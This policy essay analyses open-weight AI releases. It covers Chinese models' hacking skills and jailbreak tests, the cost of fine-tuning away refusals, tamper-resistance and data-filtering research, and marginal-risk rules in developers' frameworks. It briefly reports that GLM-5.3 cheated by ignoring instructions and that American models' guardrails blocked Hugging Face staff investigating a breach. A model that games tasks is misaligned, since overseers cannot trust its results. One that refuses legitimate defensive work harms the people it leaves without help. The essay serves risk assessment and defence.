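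The delay gave defenders a short head start, but Z.ai fixed its length in advance and apparently named no test result that would have cancelled the release. Z.ai also described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the published weights. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication, then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered while they use the companies' most capable hacking models.

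Moonshot tried a different approach in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed hacking data before releasing the model, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights and links the decision to growing fear of automated attacks.

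Removing the data works only if outsiders can't cheaply restore the ability. Filtering the biology data made little measurable difference for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is a reason for caution. A convincing test would fine-tune both K3 and K3.1 Pro for hacking and compare the results.

Both companies made these decisions case by case. Z.ai reported no hacking results in June but delayed a release because of such results in August, so practice is improving faster than written policy. But a competitor's launch or a shortage of money could reverse that improvement just as fast, and the company would not have broken any rule.

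### How well do the models refuse?

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers to test its refusals. It gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked for the same kind of help without stating a malicious purpose. Each task required the model to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) over as many as 300 turns. This test is more realistic because attackers do not usually state their intent, but it is also harder to pass because security staff make identical requests for good reasons.

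GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not measure the accuracy of these answers, so some may have been wrong.

Older Chinese models did worse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals.

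The detailed figures for GLM-5.3 come from a competitor, Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is a fair comparison of what attackers face in practice, but it does not show that Claude's refusals would be any harder to bypass than GLM-5.3's if Anthropic published the weights.

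None of these tests removed the model's refusals, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million dollars when it tested gpt-oss.

### What the models can do in an attack

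UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it. They published the results of two tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running code of its choice on the target. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws.

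The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But the one success proves that a model anyone can now download can complete such an attack without help once it is inside the network. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be, because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

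GLM-5.3 came out a month after K3 and was much stronger. KrASIA reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

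Z.ai achieved this without changing the base model. According to KrASIA, the company says the ability emerged as it expanded its training generally, while Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks. On either account, further training more than doubled the score of a model whose weights were already public. An assessment of GLM-5.2 as released would have badly underestimated what was possible with those weights. Extra hacking training barely improved OpenAI's gpt-oss, but Z.ai's gains suggest that result may not apply to newer models. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training methods and computing power, but a government might.

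The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which Pogorelec describes as cheating in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

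### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap is usually measured as the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. In the table, Opus and Mythos are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Open model | What the testers measured | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
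| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Building exploits (Anthropic) | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten runs at The Last Ones. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

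CAISI combines different tests by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

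How far V4 Pro trails American models depends on the tests used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, it was about level with American models only two months older. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. On one of the non-public tests, which involves translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On public mathematics tests the two were nearly equal. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is probably the better measure of general ability.

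The gap is smaller in hacking than in general ability, and a small gap does the most damage in hacking because defenders use that time to fix flaws before everyone has the tools to find them. For some purposes, even four months overstates the gap, because most attackers never had access to Mythos Preview but can download GLM-5.3.

Open models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates that an attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with the DeepSeek model, which partly makes up for its lower ability.

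AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will keep pace. It measured the gap before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Astra may have widened it again.

### Why the developers publish

Moonshot says that publishing K3 will speed up the spread of advanced AI and help research on artificial general intelligence. The company also had a more practical reason, since it had run out of computing power and so stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other companies can run the published weights on their own machines, so K3 can spread much further than Moonshot's servers would allow.

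Z.ai argues that openness helps defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote when it launched GLM-5.3. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them serious. The best example in its favour came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. When the site's staff tried to investigate with leading American models, the models' guardrails blocked them, so they used GLM-5.2 instead.

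Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit, but they think GLM-5.3 makes attackers significantly more capable. Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws without anyone publishing the weights, which suggests that hosted access can provide much of the defensive benefit. However, small organisations that Anthropic did not select could not use it, and the Hugging Face case shows that even a well-known company can be refused help when it urgently needs it. Hosted developers could address this by verifying defenders quickly, but Z.ai has a point until they do.

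Attackers have started to use open tools too. Axios reports that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These cases show that the risk is real, but not how much harder the attacks would have been with other software.

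Some critics object to open models on broader grounds. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, wrote that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism". That objection is little help in deciding which models are safe to publish.

The Chinese government's reasons for promoting open-source AI are partly strategic. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committee concludes that Beijing wants lasting dependence on Chinese technology. That is a plausible description of policy, but a company with too few chips to serve all its customers would have good reason to publish its weights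 without being told to by the state.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

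The exemption presumably covers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. A future model would not be public before its release, so if it contained a restricted technology, the developer might first need a licence, even if only a simplified one. China would then have a government check on open releases, for which the companies have no written rule.

But the check would mostly concern what data a model was trained on and which sectors an agent serves, rather than misuse. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry says preventing misuse is one aim, but a model that was trained on ordinary scientific papers and could guide a novice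 through making a pathogen would not obviously fall into either group.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). About a week after the announcement, Moonshot still said it planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights.

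### The House report

The congressional report came out on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation led by the two committees' Republican chairs. The chairs compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove. They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

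Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system.

The comparison with Huawei only partly works. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Alibaba also cannot switch off those copies or watch how Airbnb uses them, which is an advantage for a business. The committees have a stronger case when they warn about hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. Their warning about future versions is also stronger, because some new licences already require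 large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to compete with them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes their warning that businesses and officials can no longer "overlook or downplay" the risks. These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. An equally capable American model would pose the same danger if its developer published the weights.

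## Whether safeguards can count once outsiders can retrain the model

The frameworks of Meta, OpenAI and Google allow a developer to release a dangerous model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. A dangerous downloadable model can meet this condition only if some safeguards still work after outsiders retrain it. A developer that builds such safeguards into its model can fairly count them when assessing the risk. If no safeguards survive retraining, "release with mitigations" is just a limit on how capable a downloadable model can be.

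The argument for giving no credit has five steps:

1. A safeguard deserves credit only for the attacks it would prevent in the planned deployment.
2. After an open-weight release, some attackers can retrain the model, and others can download a copy that somebody else has retrained.
3. A safeguard that people can remove cheaply therefore prevents few attacks.
4. Every safeguard that developers can now build into the weights is cheap to remove.
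5. The remaining risk therefore depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, and the release rule becomes a limit on capability.

Meta and OpenAI already accept the second step, since they fine-tune a model before publishing it. The third depends on who would remove the safeguards, because one person can do so and share the result. Removal therefore has to be expensive enough to deter the best-equipped person who would do that, as well as the typical criminal.

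In the invented example of the 200 would-be attackers, 20 would succeed without safeguards, and the limit was two. Safeguards in the weights would have to stop 90 per cent of those successes, but in the example, refusal training stopped 20 per cent. Whether any safeguard could stop 90 per cent depends on the fourth step, and the evidence for that step varies with the kind of safeguard.

### Refusals

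Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to undo the refusals of 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings for each model. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests, and counted only those that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

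Every model reached at least 0.74, and those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The condition on general ability matters because careless retraining can ruin a model. Without that condition, one model's knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model this damaged would comply with any request but be of little practical help.

Refusals were no harder to weaken in larger models. In shorter trials, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93. Today's leading open models are much bigger, so the same may not be true of them.

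The cost of removing a model's safeguards has been low for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts an older experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues write that there are now thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users can also weaken refusals by accident, since Hossain and colleagues found that even retraining on harmless data made models more willing to comply.

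The fourth step therefore holds for refusals. Refusals are still worth including, but they are not a good reason to lower a model's risk rating.

### Training meant to resist tampering

A developer can also try to train a model so that its safeguards survive later retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one such method, TAR, as the first to withstand its developers' own red-teaming.

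TAR did much worse when others tested it. Hossain and colleagues took the protected Llama model that TAR's developers had published and got it to within 0.12 of the unprotected version's worst score. Even before any tampering, the protected model scored about 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary model, although part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much ability, especially when the safeguard still failed.

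The same researchers applied seven published defences, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack that used only a little harmful data. On one model, a carefully tuned defence reduced the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore protect a business that retrains a model on its own data without checking every document, but a determined attacker would use a stronger attack.

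This gap between developers' own tests and other people's is common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers on new defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. The best methods lasted several hundred steps when independent teams attacked them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that part of the reason is a fundamental limit on how much training can slow later retraining. It suggests that researchers look to cryptography or to changes in how models are built.

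### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering training data works differently, because removing a model's refusals cannot expose material it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, the researchers first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. Their strongest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. A more selective version, which used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents, added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

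The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about biology relevant to weapons, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless text restored none of the knowledge.

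Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps costs about 50 dollars if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is cheap but argue that the data may be the real barrier. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to make and cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the safeguard depend on how scarce the data is, and a developer can't keep other people from assembling it.

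*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the missing knowledge explains the filtered model's resistance to retraining. The researchers retrained O'Brien and colleagues' models for 293 steps, after which the filtered model scored 58.5 per cent on the retraining questions and the unfiltered one scored 68.9 per cent. When they first made an adjustment that took little compute and left the filtered model's initial answers unchanged, it reached 69.3 per cent. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

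The experiment was short, with three runs per condition, and on questions outside the practice set the adjusted filtered model still scored 54 per cent against 60. It shows that slow relearning under one attack is weak evidence about the next, but not that filtering is useless.

Several other teams have tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) steered dangerous subjects into separate modules of the network, which a developer can delete. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered the data and repeatedly trained the model to be worse at the unwanted subject.

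| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What the researchers removed | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Knowledge related to biological threats | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Dual-use subjects such as virology | About the same as filtering, in a test with about 0.5 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Proteins from viruses | Undone for less than 80 dollars |
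| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine, as a harmless stand-in | 13 times as many tokens as for a method applied after training |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as for filtering alone |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers defined recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, but in the other four studies the methods generally removed more from larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest model was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method over plain filtering rose from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion.

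The absolute numbers are less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.6 billion in all, so the share of the original training needed to undo the safeguard was

2.1 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001

or one hundredth of one per cent. On medical questions, as opposed to predicting medical text, their model still did worse than the filtered one after a longer attack.

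Roland and colleagues' method would suit a company that both hosts models and publishes weights. From one training run, the company could keep the complete model on its servers for trusted users and release a version without the dangerous modules. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method removed biology knowledge better than filtering did when some documents were mislabeled, which is useful because no filter catches everything. But Roland and colleagues tested their models only against an attacker with little data, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover part of what was removed.

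### Would it cost enough at full size?

None of these models is close to the frontier, and larger models should take more computing to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues give the best figures for how fast that amount grows with size. They trained models that analyse proteins instead of text, left all viral proteins out of the training data, and measured how much computing it took to restore the lost ability.

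The cost of retraining rose about 12 times between 150 million and 650 million parameters, a size increase of just over four times. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, it rose roughly in line with size, to between $47 and $79. Retraining a model a hundred times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one would cost up to about $8,000 if the slower trend continued, and a little under $200,000 if the faster one did. Extending either trend from protein models to language models is guesswork, but both figures are well below the $1 million that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend on gpt-oss.

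Outsiders may not need to retrain a model to get around its safeguards. Evo 2, an open model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that researchers could still use its internal representations to predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data.

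How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for a whole scientific field, and poorly for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness or obedience. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere. Hacking is an open question because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, which is a reason to be careful about Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Results also vary between developers, and OpenAI's filtering had little measurable effect on gpt-oss.

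The fourth step is too strong if it includes filtering training data. A well-filtered model can be less dangerous than an unfiltered one even after some retraining, particularly if the missing data is hard to find. But a developer doesn't need a special allowance for safeguards to get credit for this, because a model that stays below the capability threshold after serious retraining also passes a plain capability limit.

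### Information supplied at run time

A user can also give a filtered model the missing facts in the prompt or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each paired with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well.

The researchers then added circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The models became much worse at using the summaries, so the two safeguards complement each other. But when the researchers retrained the models and also gave them the summaries, no combination of defences worked.

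How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is good for isolated facts but weaker for a novice who has a stack of papers and can't follow them, because explaining difficult material is one of the things language models do best. A filtered model may be worse at explaining them because it lacks the background, but picking an answer out of a summary does not test that ability.

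If the necessary documents are public, a developer should test the filtered model with those documents and a search tool before counting filtering as a safeguard. Filtering deserves more credit if the documents are secret or very hard to find. On a hosted service, a filtered model's ability to use documents it is given can be an advantage, because the developer could connect the model to a specialist database only for users it has checked.

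### Hosted safeguards also fail

A supporter of open models can fairly reply that hosted safeguards fail too. Rathi and Radford write that easily found jailbreaks defeat even the classifiers around hosted models.

This is a reason to test hosted safeguards harder, but it does not make the two channels equal. A host can repair the damage. In the example of the 200 attackers, the hosted model led to one successful attack a year with its safeguards working and 20 without them. If a jailbreak disabled everything for a share *x* of the year, the total would stay within the limit of two as long as

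20*x* + (1 − *x*) ≤ 2

which gives *x* ≤ 1/19, or about 19 days a year. A company that notices jailbreaks and patches them within a few days could stay within that. When somebody posts a copy of an open model without refusals, the safeguard is gone for that model permanently.

The calculation makes hosting look safer than it is in one respect, because a company can patch only the jailbreaks it finds. An attacker who keeps one secret might use it for months. Monitoring and bans are most useful in this case, because somebody working on a weapon probably needs help many times, and each suspicious conversation gives the company another chance to notice, close the account and, in a serious case, call the police. If the attacker needs only a single dangerous answer, it is much harder to catch in time.

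Publishing weights can also weaken the safeguards on hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find flaws in similar closed models, and that these flaws would be harder to find through a monitored service. A company that publishes one version of a model and hosts another should count this among the risks of the open release.

### What would count as proof?

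No test can prove that a safeguard will withstand every attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs show only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. A developer can show only that the safeguard withstood attackers with a certain budget using the best methods known at the time.

A developer can't show that a safeguard will survive retraining just by documenting what it filtered out of the training data. Rosati and colleagues prove that a model can contain no information about the right answers and still learn them in a single step of retraining. Their example is artificial, but it means that the developer has to test the safeguard by attacking the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open model requires testing it under malicious fine-tuning.

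A convincing test would use the full-size version the developer intends to publish, and the developer would report how much computing power and data the attackers had. Some attackers should come from outside the company, because developers' own results have often failed to hold up. The attackers should also have search tools and relevant documents, and the developer should check that the altered model is still capable enough to be useful.

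Meta's framework is closest to accepting this kind of proof, because Meta already assumes that people will retrain an open model. Meta would need to set a minimum budget for its own retraining and count refusals only if the model still refuses afterward. OpenAI could use the results to support a claim of robustness, one of the three claims it allows for safeguards against misuse. It would have to show that attackers starting from the published weights could not reach High capability, and say beforehand which scores would count as High.

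Google would need to add the test to its safety case and not count monitoring or account bans that end when the weights are published. Anthropic's change would be the simplest because it already asks developers to consider what a thief could do with the weights. A safeguard that would stop a well-equipped thief from misusing a stolen model would also stop the same person from misusing a downloaded one.

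xAI would have to measure how many restricted questions a model answers without its filters and after retraining, which its limit of 1 in 20 did not clearly require even when it was in force. For Mistral and the Chinese developers, the difficulty comes earlier. Moonshot could run such a test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it has no published threshold that would tell anyone how low a hacking score is low enough.

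## Whether models already available should lower the bar

A developer with a dangerous model can make a marginal risk argument, which is that publishing the model would change little because people can already download something almost as dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, at least six of thirteen published frameworks compared a company's models with its competitors' in this way. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all leave some room for the argument, but on very different terms.

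### One invented model under four frameworks

In the invented example of the 200 would-be attackers, publishing a model led to 16 successful attacks a year, and the developer's limit was two. Suppose another company has already published a model that would let 15 of those 16 people succeed. The new model is slightly stronger and would let the sixteenth succeed too. Both models exceed every developer's threshold for biological weapons, and both stop refusing once somebody retrains them.

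OpenAI would still rate the new model High, because it measures help with biology against the tools of 2021. But it may relax the safeguards it requires if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It sets four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
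- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI could easily confirm the facts by downloading the existing model and testing it. It could also argue that one extra attack is not a "meaningful" increase, since it does not define the word. But the last condition would block publication of the weights if both models lose their refusals after retraining, because the new model would then be no better protected than the old one. A hosted version would meet this condition easily, because even weak filters protect people more than no filters. The clause is therefore much more useful for loosening the safeguards on a hosted model than for publishing weights. It still drew criticism within a day of its publication (Fortune, 2025).

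OpenAI can also take the existing model into account without meeting the four conditions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. The group could give the existing model a lot of weight and recommend publication without announcing any change in requirements. Readers might still notice, since OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

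Google sets no such conditions. It compares the new model with a world without generative AI, so the model stays at the critical level. But when Google's reviewers assess the remaining risk, they may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same level with less effective safeguards. If one has, Google's release would be "less likely to materially increase risk". The reviewers would need a safety case, but they could accept one extra attack a year without announcing that they had taken a rival's model into account.

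Google's rule on weight security is looser still. Google may accept its existing security if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. If anyone can download one of those models, that model has no weight security, and Google would match it even with none of its own. Google could therefore meet the security condition without using its exception for open releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google DeepMind a lower score because version 3.0 of its framework allowed it to justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

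At Anthropic, publishing the new model would depart from the company's plan to keep classifiers around such models. If Anthropic wanted to go ahead anyway, it would have to analyse the absolute risk, which here is 16 attacks a year, and could not report only the one it had added. If it judged the risk from the whole industry to be high and relied partly on marginal risk, it would also have to explain:

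- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. These are good rules on disclosure and approval, but they set no limit on the risk Anthropic may accept. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was much stricter. It let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency, and only after consulting governments.

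Meta has no clause that relaxes safeguards because of a rival. Its "net new" test leaves out any help from general-purpose AI, so the existing model does not take biological attacks off Meta's list. Meta would put that model in its "reference class", a set of comparable models from Meta and other developers. It uses the class to predict what a new model will be able to do and which tests and safeguards it will need, and it publishes the results for both.

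Other companies' models could still affect Meta's rating through its uplift studies, because Meta's definition allows the control group to use "existing AI models". The new model will seem to add far less if the control group has the existing open model than if it has only textbooks and the internet. Meta doesn't specify which comparison determines the rating, so the rating could be high or moderate depending on the study's design. The baseline is clearer for most of Meta's hacking scenarios, because Meta compares the cost or time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

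### The case for counting other models

If the developer keeps the new model private, the 15 people who can use the existing one will still carry out their attacks. The decision prevents one attack a year, and everybody loses the benefits of the new model. A developer that refuses to publish because of all 16 attacks is counting 15 that it can't prevent.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this reasoning into a method. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

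1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found too little research to establish how much risk open models add. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because each covered only some of the method's steps. This was a fair criticism of confident warnings about open models in 2024, but a lack of evidence does not show that the added risk is low.

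*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also prefers marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a generally sensible approach and note that it is easier to measure than the total risk of a rare catastrophe. European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

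Most of the criticism concerns the narrower practice of comparing a new model with last month's best open model. A developer that does this is asking what one more release adds, whereas Kapoor and colleagues asked what open models add to pre-existing technologies. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

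### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer applies the limit of two attacks a year to the increase over the best open model. Each new open model adds 1.5 attacks, so every release passes. If one such model comes out each month, the total after a year is

12 × 1.5 = 18 attacks a year

This is nine times the limit, although no developer has broken its rule. Percentages make the problem worse. If developers accept any model that is at most 20 per cent more dangerous than the best open one, and the first model causes one attack a year, the total after 12 more releases could be

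1.2¹² ≈ 8.9

and after 24 releases it could be about 79. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth of this kind. It concludes that open-weight releases must not depend on comparisons with earlier open-weight releases, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Measuring each increase in absolute terms would make the growth slower and steadier but would not stop it.

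Actual increases in capability can be larger and closer together. Z.ai's open models more than doubled their ExploitBench score in the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that one company's restraint doesn't stop this growth. That is true if the company has no influence on others, but any model it releases becomes part of the comparison for the next company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this gets worse if companies also count the models they expect from rivals, because each can then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. Williams and colleagues add that a single careless developer can set the standard for everybody.

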